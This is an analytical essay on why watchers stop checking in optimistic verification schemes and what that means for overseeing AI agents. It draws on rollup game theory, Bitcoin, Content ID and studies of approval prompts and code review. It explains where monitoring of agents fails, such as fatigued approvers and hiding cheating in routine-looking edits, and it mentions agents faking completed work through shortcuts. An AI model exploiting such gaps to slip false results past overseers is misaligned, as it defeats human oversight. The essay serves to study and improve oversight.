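| Bond | Reward | Cheating | Checking | False and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$200 | \$100 | 1% | 83% | 0.17% (1 in 600) |
| \$2,000 | \$1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 0.07% (1 in 1,500) |
| \$2,000 | \$100 | 1% | 33% | 0.67% (1 in 150) |

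Raising the bond and the reward tenfold reduces both cheating and checking, and cuts uncaught false results by more than half. If the bond rises but the reward stays at \$100, perhaps because the system destroys the difference, the proposer cheats as often as before but the watcher checks less, so four times as many false results get through.

When watchers also have something of their own to lose, a larger bond can increase uncaught cheating, even if the entire bond goes to them. Mamageishvili and Felten find that this happens until the bond reaches $\sqrt{GL}$, after which uncaught cheating falls. In their example, the turning point is \$10 million, though raising the bond from \$1 million to \$10 million increases the failure rate by only about 8%.

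Alves and colleagues write that cheating in EigenAI has a negative expected payoff at any reasonable probability of a challenge. To deter a proposer, that probability has to exceed $G/(G+B)$, which is 83% with the \$200 bond and 33% with the \$2,000 one. Because of the dilemma, a designer can't assume that watchers will check that often.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties regain their effect in simulations of finite populations, where people copy peers who are doing better. Severe penalties tended to wipe out crime. When inspectors were very scarce, the penalty stopped mattering and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was rare at first, everyone ended up a criminal. These results are hard to apply to rollups because a strategy that nobody uses can never return in the simulations, whereas a new attacker can target a rollup at any time.

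### Honest mistakes

The game treats every false result as deliberate, but most of an agent's errors will be accidental, and its error rate won't depend on how closely people watch. The watcher will then check the work only when the error rate is above $c/R$.

Making an agent more accurate can leave more errors in the database, because watchers earn money only when they catch one. Suppose a check costs \$1, a catch earns \$100, and 2% of the agent's edits are wrong. Each check earns \$2 on average, so watchers check everything and no errors become final. If the vendor then improves the agent until only 0.5% of its edits are wrong, a check earns 50 cents on average, which is less than it costs. The watchers leave, and five errors in every thousand edits become final instead of none.

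Watchers also don't know the true error rate. They have to estimate it from errors somebody has caught, and when people check less, they catch fewer errors, so the agent looks more reliable than it is.

A watcher can earn more from checking if it can tell which results are likely to be wrong. For example, merging two customers named Maria Lopez is riskier than correcting a postcode, so a watcher could profitably check only the merges. Most of the remaining errors would then be in edits that look routine, and a dishonest vendor would hide its cheating there.

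### Why more watchers may not help

Recruiting more watchers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but when checking takes effort, it also affects each watcher's willingness to check. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. For this calculation, they assume that an honest validator always checks.

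Suppose $n$ watchers get no reward for a catch, but each loses $L$ if a false result becomes final. They might be customers who keep money on the same rollup. A fraction $q$ of results is false, and this rate is fixed. If each watcher skips a check with probability $s$, then one that skips loses $L$ only if the result is false and the other $n-1$ watchers skip it too. In equilibrium, that expected loss equals the cost of checking:

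$$qL\,s^{\,n-1} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = r^{1/(n-1)} \quad\text{with}\quad r = \frac{c}{qL}.$$

The probability that nobody checks is therefore

$$s^n = r^{\,n/(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a check costs \$1, 1% of results are false, and each watcher would lose \$1,000. Then $r = 0.1$. A lone watcher would check every result, because it would otherwise lose an average of \$10 to save \$1. With more watchers, the figures are:

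| Watchers | Each one checks | Average number of checks per result | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

A hundred watchers together do more than twice as much checking as one, but because nobody coordinates them, some results get four checks while almost a tenth get none.

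Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. The theory predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm the first prediction but typically fail to find the second. Real groups may therefore do better than the table suggests, but the experiments don't support the idea that ten watchers give five times the protection of two.

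A proposer that cheats deliberately also adjusts how often it cheats. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, watchers who catch a false claim split the reward. The chance that nobody checks stays at about 0.1% however many watchers there are, because at that level cheating just breaks even. But with more watchers, each expects a smaller share of the reward, so cheating has to be more common before checking is worth the cost. Increasing the number of watchers from one to twelve raises the cheating rate almost sixfold, from 0.9 to 5.3 claims per million, and the rate of uncaught fraud rises in the same proportion. Mamageishvili and Felten advise having as few watchers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

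In *Games in Public Announcement*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Liu and Zeng (2025) disagree with Mamageishvili and Felten and recommend more watchers. This is largely because, in their model, a watcher that stayed silent can be fined when another one catches a false result. If the fine is large compared with the reward, being one of many idle watchers becomes expensive, so a bigger group can help. If the fine is small, splitting the reward has the larger effect, as Mamageishvili and Felten found. Liu and Zeng also show that some watchers may never check while the others do all the checking. When this outcome is possible, it involves less fraud than the one in which everyone checks occasionally.

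Their advice to limit losses in the worst equilibrium by reducing the proposer's deposit also doesn't always work. In their own formula for a single watcher, a smaller deposit increases the losses if neither side gets a fixed payment.

Li's model of many attackers and watchers shows that adding watchers without limit never brings the expected number of uncaught attacks down to zero. The model also has a bleaker outcome, in which so many watchers compete for the reward that none of them checks and every attacker attacks. Liu and Zeng are right to reject this outcome, because if nobody else were checking, a single watcher that started would collect the reward for every attack without sharing it.

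The forum post on rollups considers four groups that might check without a special reward: holders of the rollup's token, developers who build on it, altruists, and the liquidity providers who pay out withdrawals early. It treats only the last as a serious candidate. Token holders and developers can leave the checking to each other, but a liquidity provider has to check for itself because it has already paid the customer. If another watcher proves the result false, the withdrawal is cancelled and the provider loses its money. A provider that advances \$1 million should pay for a \$1 check as long as it thinks the chance of fraud is above one in a million. Below that, it might skip the check unless it was very averse to risk.

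### Challenging on a suspicion

We have assumed so far that a watcher who checks a result learns for certain whether it is false. Re-running a rollup's transactions gives that certainty, but looking at two customer records often leaves the watcher with only a suspicion, and a wrong challenge costs money.

Let the proposer's bond be $b$, and suppose a challenger must post a bond equal to a fraction $g$ of it. The challenger wins $b$ if the result is false, loses $gb$ if it is correct, and spends $c$ either way. If it believes the result is false with probability $P$, a challenge pays when

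$$Pb - (1-P)gb - c > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P > \frac{g + c/b}{1+g}.$$

With a \$1,000 proposer's bond, a \$10 cost and a challenger's bond half the size of the proposer's, a watcher can expect to profit from a dispute only if it is more than 34% sure that the result is false. If the two bonds are equal, the threshold rises to 50.5%. Even with the smaller challenger's bond, a vendor could submit many results that each looked 30% likely to be wrong, and no profit-seeking watcher would dispute any of them.

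The threshold is much lower if inspection is conclusive. The watcher then spends $c$ to inspect the result and challenges only if it is false, so it never loses its own bond. The middle term disappears, and inspecting pays when $Pb > c$, or $P > c/b$. In the example, that is 1% instead of 34%. The challenger's bond costs a rollup's watchers very little because they can be certain before they risk it, but it would discourage most complaints about an agent's judgement.

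The bond exists to stop people from challenging at random. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models this possibility by having the watcher first decide whether to pay for a search, then letting it challenge even if it hasn't searched. The intended outcome, an honest proposer and no challenges, is stable when searching is free but not when it costs even a little.

In Landis's worked example, the two bonds are equal, a successful challenger gets half the proposer's bond, a search costs 1/24 of a bond, and an uncaught fraud is worth 24 bonds. Landis reports that the proposer is honest only 67 times out of 96, or about 70% of the time. That is not an equilibrium, because the figure comes from setting the watcher's total payoff to zero, when the watcher should be indifferent between its options. At that rate of fraud, the watcher would do better to search every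 time. If we solve the same example for indifference, the proposer cheats one time in 12 and the watcher searches 24 times in 25, so about one result in 300 is false and uncaught. Landis's conclusion that search costs destroy the honest equilibrium still holds, but the problem is far smaller than the 70% figure implies.

Liu and Zeng compare checking work with guessing, which means challenging it without checking. If watchers get no fixed pay, a successful challenge earns \$100 and a failed one loses \$50, guessing is the better choice only when a check costs more than about \$33. They don't consider guessing for rollups, because a challenger that can't show the faulty step will lose. Guessing becomes viable where an authority investigates each complaint, as when players report each other for cheating in a game. The data manager in the customer-database example is such an authority. A low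 challenger's bond would bring the data manager many speculative complaints, while a high one would keep the account manager from reporting a merge that only looked odd.

### Operator's claim that honesty is an equilibrium

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) applies challenge windows to agent tasks in general, including software contributions, security audits and the evaluation of AI models. An agent is the proposer, and one or more verifiers, who post their own bonds, act as adjudicator. Others can challenge either the agent's result or the verifiers' ruling, and the process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full window.

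Shi and Joo claim that correct work is a Nash equilibrium of this system as long as

$$B > \frac{F}{P_e},$$

where $B$ is the bond, $F$ is the cost of challenging and $P_e$ is the estimated probability that an error exists. They also assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost.

Rearranging the condition gives $P_e > F/B$, the watcher's rule from the two-player game, under which checking pays only while errors are common enough. With a \$1,000 bond and a \$20 cost, the error rate must stay above 2%. If it falls to 0.1%, the bond has to exceed \$20,000. At 0.01% the bond has to exceed \$200,000, and if all the work were correct, no finite bond would be enough.

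Honesty is therefore not a Nash equilibrium whenever finding errors costs money. If every agent is honest and every challenger checks, a challenger can save \$20 per task by stopping. But if challengers stop, an agent can gain by cheating. The equilibrium that exists is mixed, with errors occurring at a rate of exactly $F/B$, where the condition just fails to hold.

This is hard to see in the proof because $P_e$ stands for two different probabilities. In the challenger's calculation, it is the chance that a result is wrong, but in the agent's, it is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result. In a system that works well, the first should be close to zero and the second close to one, so a single number cannot represent both.

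The condition also leaves out the agent's gain from cheating. Suppose the bond is \$1,000, a challenge costs \$20 and both probabilities are 5%. The condition is met, since it requires a bond of only \$400. But an agent that stands to make \$500 from an uncaught false result would expect to gain \$475 and lose \$50 in penalties, so it would cheat.

Shi and Joo's argument works for errors that people come across without searching. When a customer gets a confirmation email with the wrong address, $P_e$ is close to one, and complaining is worthwhile whenever the reward outweighs the trouble. Landis's result for free searches supports them here. The argument fails for errors that take work to find, such as a subtle flaw in a security audit, and several of the applications they propose involve such errors.

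Proponents expect the protocol to become more effective as AI models improve, because challenging will get cheaper and errors will be easier to detect. But better models will also make fewer errors. If the cost of checking halves while the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the bond required to make checking worthwhile becomes five times larger. The required bond shrinks only if checking costs fall faster than error rates.

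Shi and Joo recognise part of the problem. They note that rational agents may consider the chance of an error negligible when a task attracts little attention, and they propose subsidised challengers, whom the system would pay to investigate whether or not they expect a profit. With a \$1,000 bond, a \$20 cost and an error rate of 0.1%, a check earns an average of \$1 from catching errors, so the subsidy would have to cover the other \$19. Checking every one of a thousand daily tasks would require \$19,000 a day in subsidies. Subsidising only some of the checks costs less, but they must still be frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable. A challenger that receives \$19 whether or not it finds an error can also take the money without checking.

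## Do watchers check in practice?

Skipping a check has no visible effect while every result is correct. Nobody can tell how many watchers have stopped checking until a false result appears, as one did in Bitcoin in July 2015.

### Bitcoin's miners

Bitcoin was introducing a rule called BIP66, which required a stricter format for signatures. It was to take effect once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks came from miners whose software signalled support, which happened early on 4 July. As expected, a small miner that had not upgraded then produced an invalid block, which the rest of the network should have rejected. But miners with roughly half of Bitcoin's mining power were extending the chain without validating the blocks they built on. They accepted the invalid block, and the invalid branch grew to six blocks over an hour and forty minutes.

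The developer Gregory Maxwell wrote on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2015) that nearly a majority of the mining power seemed to be starting on the next block before receiving and checking the last one. Peter Todd, another developer, explained that this gives miners a head start because a new block takes time to spread across the network.

These miners had signalled that they would enforce the new rule, and their own income was at stake. Several large miners lost more than \$50,000 in income, yet a second false branch still reached three blocks the following evening. Users of lightweight wallets were also exposed, because these wallets rely on miners to validate blocks. Developers told them to wait for 30 extra blocks after a payment before trusting it.

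The verifier's dilemma therefore describes how some professionals behave, even with their own money at risk. But the figure of one half doesn't apply to overseeing agents, because the time pressure is different. A miner falls further behind its competitors with every second it spends checking, while a rollup's watcher has days. An employee who has to clear a queue of agent edits before lunch faces time pressure somewhere between the two.

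### Challenges on Ethereum

There is much less evidence from rollups. In September 2023, Ed Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, said that there had been no fault-proof attempt on Arbitrum's main network. There had been one failed attempt on a copy of Arbitrum, which existed on a fork of Ethereum that inherited its contracts. Optimism's main network had no working fault proofs then. They went live on 10 June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024).

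Watchers have stopped real attacks on the Rainbow Bridge, which moves assets between Ethereum's main network and another blockchain, NEAR. Anyone who locks up a deposit can report NEAR's latest blocks to a contract on Ethereum. Automated watchdogs compare each report with the real NEAR chain and challenge it if the two differ. If a false report were accepted, the bridge could lose all its funds.

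In August 2022, an attacker submitted a false block to the Rainbow Bridge on a Saturday, apparently hoping that the security team would be away. Watchdogs defeated it within 31 seconds and the attacker lost 5 ether, according to *on the Rainbow Bridge attack during the weekend* (2022), an account by the chief executive of Aurora Labs, which develops the bridge. The security team checked that all was well. The company had considered raising the deposit to discourage attacks, but decided against it because fewer people could afford to take part.

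A similar attack in May 2022 also failed, but the watchdog that caught it didn't get the reward. When it challenged the false block on Ethereum, trading bots that scan pending transactions copied the challenge and got theirs in first. The bots collected 2.5 ether, according to crypto.news' *NEAR Protocol’s Rainbow Bridge Escapes Potential Heist, Hacker Loses 2.5 ETH*. The bridge still had watchdogs three months later, so their operators presumably had reasons other than the reward.

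This is encouraging for work that a program can check, but it is weak evidence about whether watchers would check work that takes a person an hour to judge. Comparing a reported block with a public chain takes almost no effort and gives a definite answer.

### What an absence of disputes can mean

Arbitrum's few years without a false claim are consistent with deterrence. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a rollup with hourly claims and one watcher would see a false claim only about once in 125 years. But the record would look the same if every watcher had stopped checking and no attacker had noticed. It also isn't evidence of whether outsiders would have watched, because only parties on an approved list could open a challenge on Arbitrum at the time.

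To separate the two explanations, we need the probability that somebody catches a false result when one occurs. A network with no false results provides no data on this. The forked chain and the two attacks on the bridge provide three attempts, all of which failed. If watchers catch each false result with probability $p$, they catch three in a row with probability $p^3$, which is above 5% whenever $p$ is above 0.37. The two systems are not interchangeable, but even if they were, their combined record could not rule out that watchers miss six false results in ten.

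Anyone could re-run a rollup's whole history from its public data to find out whether a false result ever became final. Finding one would prove inattention, but a clean history would leave the question open, because perhaps nobody tried to submit a false result. Measuring how often watchers check requires either planted false results or records of which watchers re-ran which results.

### Decisions that stand unless someone objects

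Some large institutions have run something close to optimistic verification for years, with the affected person as the watcher. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with files that rightsholders supply. A match produces a claim, which may block the video or send its advertising revenue to the rightsholder. The claim stands unless the uploader disputes it. In the United States, a health insurer's refusal to pay stands unless the patient appeals.

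The YouTube figures below are the company's own, as reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The insurance figures come from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF analysed federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, counting only care from providers in the plan's network.

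| | Decisions | Challenged | Challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims, 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |
| Denied insurance claims, 2024 | about 85 million | at least 0.31% | 34% to 37% |

The insurance figure is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of denials on appeal, but its published counts give 63%. The federal data leave out small numbers, which may explain the gap.

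In both systems, more than 99% of decisions go unchallenged, even though the people affected have more reason to check than most watchers of a rollup do. YouTube notifies uploaders of claims and lets them file a dispute at any time, so the length of the window doesn't explain the low dispute rate there.

Many people who don't object probably agree with the decision, since someone who put a hit song in a video knows it. The stakes are also often small, because rightsholders chose to collect the advertising revenue in over 90% of copyright claims and many videos earn very little. For insurance, a quarter of the reasons given for denials were administrative, such as duplicate or incomplete paperwork, and a doctor's office can sometimes submit a new claim instead of appealing.

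But some people don't appeal insurance decisions because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal in the past year.

Even people who object tend to give up once their objection is rejected. According to YouTube, rightsholders rejected 1.4 million Content ID disputes in the second half of 2023, and the uploaders dropped 94% of them. Yet 54% of the appeals that uploaders filed in the same period succeeded.

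### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

It would be a mistake to conclude that two-thirds of Content ID claims, or a third of insurance denials, are wrong. People choose which decisions to challenge, and they are more likely to challenge one that looks wrong. Suppose a fraction $e$ of decisions is wrong, and that people challenge a wrong decision with probability $a$ and a correct one with probability $b$. If the adjudicator is always right, the share of challenges that succeed is

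$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)b}.$$

The denominator is the overall challenge rate, which is public, as is the success rate. That gives two numbers for three unknowns, so many error rates fit. Out of every 100,000 insurance denials, patients appeal about 310 and win about 110. All of the following cases would produce those figures:

| Wrong denials per 100,000 | Wrong denials that patients appeal | Share of wrong denials corrected |
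|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 110 | 2.2% |
| 30,000 | 110 | 0.4% |

The data show only that between 0.1% and 99.8% of denials were wrong. If the true figure is 0.1%, the appeals system corrected every wrong denial, and if it is 99.8%, the system corrected almost none of them. To narrow that range, someone would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

Even the lower limit assumes that a successful challenge exposed a real mistake, which is doubtful at YouTube. The company says it cannot determine who owns a work, so the rightsholder who made the claim decides the dispute. The uploader wins if the rightsholder releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, so some uploaders win only because nobody replied. The insurer likewise decides the first appeal against its own denial.

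Dispute rates are more useful for comparing similar systems than for measuring how many errors each one makes. In the second half of 2023, uploaders contested 7.5% of the removals requested through YouTube's public form, but only 1.8% and 1.5% of those requested through two tools with restricted access. In each case the uploader had lost a video, so the difference probably reflects the quality of the requests. Reviewers rejected about 6% of requests through the public form as abusive, compared with less than 1% through each of the other tools. A company with two agents doing the same job for similar customers could compare their complaint rates in the same way.

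One good complaint can also correct many decisions, because automated systems repeat their mistakes. A news channel once supplied Content ID with public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against everyone else who used it, including NASA. When YouTube removes a faulty reference file, it releases every claim based on that file. An agent that merges two customers' records because they share a name will probably make the same mistake with other customers. If the operator looks for similar merges after the first complaint, far fewer people need to object.

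### Approving an agent's actions one by one

There is more direct evidence about agents, mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its original default was pre-approval, meaning it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure doesn't show how carefully users check, just as an absence of disputes on a rollup doesn't show whether anyone is checking it. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of all commands. To measure how carefully people check, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%)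 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default in place of the prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

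Anthropic had a product decision to justify, and its testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt them. A developer with a real database might check commands more carefully. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the automatic check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

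Other evidence also suggests that people tire of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command to run a script but not the script's effects. Because the sample includes only cases of damage, it can't be used to estimate how often such settings lead to harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. It recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

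People object more often when they have more to judge. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have rejected a plan only because they changed their minds about what they wanted, but they must at least have read it.

### From approving to interrupting

With experience, users shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9% (a turn is the agent's work between user messages). Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still overseeing the agent, and that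 effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action.

Interruptions are the closest thing in the data to a challenge window, since the agent acts first and the user objects afterwards. But their rise is limited evidence that users check more, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval does more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The data don't show what share of harmful actions users stopped in time.

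Humans were also less involved in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agent actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. A watcher who follows this pattern will be more likely to let an edit through unchecked when it is difficult to understand.

### Reviewing code before it is merged

Developers can catch an agent's mistakes later, when it submits its finished work. On GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code, an agent usually submits this work as a pull request, a set of changes that someone can review before merging them into the project. This is still a form of pre-approval, but the reviewer sees a whole piece of work, as a watcher would.

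*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with time, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the increase. But a higher approval rate doesn't prove that more bugs got through, and some reviewers may have correctly learned which work to trust.

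Other measurements suggest more human review of agents' work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

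Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, the figure was 29% for agent pull requests and 35% for human ones. Their counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent pull requests in those repositories and 31% of the human ones.

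The content of those reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a test, compared with under 2% on human work. The remaining comments may not reflect careful reading either, because Duma and colleagues had to count even a bare "thanks" as human review. But people also inspect code on their own machines, which leaves no record on GitHub.

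Agarwal and colleagues show that agent pull requests get more independent review than human work if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the work in 40.1% of agent pull requests, and the comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. In a scheme with challenge windows, the developer belongs with the proposer, so those agent pull requests would have had no outside watcher.

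### Is review afterwards better?

There is fairly strong evidence that asking a person to approve each small action works badly. In the customer database, where ten of each day's 1,000 edits are wrong, a reviewer as attentive as Anthropic's testers would stop one or two bad edits a day. A reviewer who did as badly as the testers did late in a session would stop one every two days. Watchers who found just two of the ten before the window closed would therefore do better than the approval prompts.

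It is unknown whether they would find two. Interruptions and review comments show that people are active, but they don't measure the share of errors people catch, and faults can be hard to see in finished work. At the laboratory Passi and Singh studied, some agents appeared to have completed a scientific task until closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. The two measures that did best in Anthropic's data were the automatic check and the review of plans, both of which happen before the agent acts. This supports replacing many small approvals with a few substantial ones, which is different from moving review to the end.

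Catching a bad action late is also less useful than catching it early if it can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

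## How can watchers be paid or tested so that they keep checking?

A watcher that earns money only by catching errors stops looking when errors become rare. A flat fee for each check doesn't solve this, because the watcher can take the fee without checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner found neither option sufficient when they designed Truebit, so they kept the reward for finding errors and made sure there would always be some to find.

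### Truebit's deliberate errors

Truebit forces an error in about one task in 1,000 and awards a prize to a watcher who challenges it. The party doing the computation, called the solver, prepares a correct answer and a wrong one and posts a hash of each. A random draw then decides which one it must present. The draw combines the next Ethereum block's hash, which the solver can't predict, with a secret number that the solver fixed in advance and the watchers don't know. Watchers must decide whether to challenge before they can learn the outcome. If a watcher challenges a forced error, the solver reveals the secret number to prove that the system required the error, and hands over the correct answer.

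If a fraction $f$ of tasks has a forced error and the prize is $J$, a check that costs $c$ pays on average whenever $fJ > c$, however honest the solvers are. At Truebit's rate of forced errors, a \$1 check needs a prize of at least \$1,000. In the earlier example, watchers left when the agent's error rate fell to 0.5% and a \$1 check earned only 50 cents on average. If the company planted errors in another 1% of edits and paid \$100 for those too, a check would earn \$1.50 on average, which would bring the watchers back.

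Truebit's customers pay for the prizes. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a \$1 computation would cost between \$6 and \$51. That can still save money on Ethereum, where thousands of machines would otherwise repeat the work, but it would make little sense for a company that could hire one reviewer to read everything.

Large prizes also attract people who want to win them without checking anything. A solver knows when its own error is forced, so it could challenge itself under many names and take most of the prize. To prevent this, Truebit at least halves each challenger's payment for every additional challenge. But an attacker can exploit that rule by challenging a forced error a hundred times, which leaves almost nothing for the honest watchers, and then submitting a false result once they give up. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that watchers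 pick tasks at random, so that the attacker can't predict which ones they will check. With an average of five honest watchers per task, the chance that none of them checks a given task is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. This defence works only if the watchers stay while the attack is wiping out their income.

Mamageishvili and Felten show that planted errors could work for rollups too. Suppose a watcher pays $c$ to check a claim, earns $R$ for catching a false one, and loses a deposit $L$ for missing one. Checking always pays if the protocol's designer posts false claims at a rate above $c/(R+L)$. In their example of a \$1 billion rollup, one false claim in 1.1 million is enough. At one claim an hour, that is one false claim every 125 years, and no real watcher would stay alert that long. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected this kind of problem and thought watchers might need higher pay than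 solvers because people dislike irregular income. Smaller prizes and more frequent planted errors would probably work better.

### Arbitrum's attention challenges

In 2019, Felten proposed testing whether watchers had computed the correct result, without posting any false ones. In the version he later published with Mamageishvili, the proposer has run a computation $f$ on an input $x$, and the test goes as follows:

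1. The proposer publishes $x$ and a value $g^r$, where $r$ is a random number that it keeps secret. It withholds the result, $f(x)$.
2. The watcher has a secret key $k$ and a public key $g^k$. The proposer and the watcher can each calculate $g^{rk}$, but nobody else can.
3. The watcher computes $f(x)$. If the hash of $g^{rk}$ and $f(x)$ is below a set threshold, it must post a short answer. Otherwise it must stay silent.
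4. If the watcher gets this wrong, the proposer can prove it by revealing $r$. The watcher loses its deposit, half of which goes to the proposer, and the system destroys the rest.

A watcher that hasn't computed $f(x)$ can't tell whether it has to answer. Let $P$ be the chance that it must, $m$ the payment for a correct answer and $a$ the cost of posting one. Checking is better than not checking when

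$$-c + P(m-a) > -PL, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P > \frac{c}{m-a+L}.$$

If a check costs \$1, the deposit is \$10,000, and the payment covers only the cost of posting an answer, the watcher has to answer just over one claim in 10,000. At one claim an hour, that is about once every 14 months.

The threat of losing a deposit keeps a registered watcher working, but it gives nobody a reason to register. To attract watchers, the average payment, $P(m-a)$, must also cover the cost of the check and the interest the watcher could have earned on its deposit. If the watcher answers once in 10,000 claims, each answer has to pay more than \$10,000. The protocol therefore pays every watcher's full costs. Mamageishvili and Felten find that rare, very large payments are the cheapest way to do this, though no protocol can pay an arbitrarily large sum at once.

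The main way to cheat is to get $f(x)$ from someone else, so the proposer has to withhold it, whereas a rollup would normally publish it immediately. Watchers can still share one computation, and a dishonest proposer can give the answer to its friends. The scheme also adds complexity that rollup designers would rather avoid. At least one chain appears to use something similar. A promotional post on Binance Square describes an "Attention Challenge v2" on Xai, a blockchain whose watchers earn tokens through a kind of lottery.

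### How many watchers to have

Mamageishvili and Felten advise having as few watchers as possible, but this assumes that all of them are online. They also recommend spares, and their model shows how much these matter. The table uses the same \$1 billion example, and its last column assumes that one watcher is offline without the proposer or the other watchers knowing.

| Watchers | Each one checks | Uncaught false claims per billion, all online | Uncaught false claims per billion, one offline |
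|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 909 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 61 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 | 9 |

A single watcher is about six times safer than twelve when all are online, but if one goes offline, twelve are about a hundred times safer, because a system with a single watcher then has nobody checking. Since computers do fail, a designer should give up a little security on ordinary days to avoid that outcome.

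Relying on outsiders as backup watchers may not work. Mamageishvili and Felten also consider "silent" watchers, who put down no deposit but can challenge a false claim that the registered watchers have missed. With one registered watcher and one silent one, the silent one never checks, even if catching a false claim would also earn it the registered watcher's deposit. The proposer could also act as a silent watcher. It could post a false claim, wait for the registered watchers to miss it, and then challenge it to collect their deposits.

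### Proof of Diligence

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying watchers for showing that they re-ran the transactions. A watcher records the rollup's state after each transaction and hashes the record into a single root, which nobody publishes. It then feeds that root and its own secret key into a verifiable random function. The function outputs a number between 0 and 1, which nobody without the key can predict, and a proof that the watcher calculated it correctly. If the number is low enough, the watcher wins a bounty and publishes its proof. The other watchers check the proof against their own records, and a watcher that submits a false one loses its deposit.

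The rollup's operator pays the bounties. With ten equal watchers, each wins about 20% of the time, so the bounty must be more than five times the cost of a check for watchers to profit. Sheng and colleagues put that cost at 0.6 cents per batch of transactions and estimate that a 3-cent bounty would earn a watcher 6% a year on about \$56,000. But they count the cost of checking only for the batches on which the watcher wins. A watcher that checks every batch would roughly break even at 3 cents, and would need a bounty of about 5.4 cents to earn 6%.

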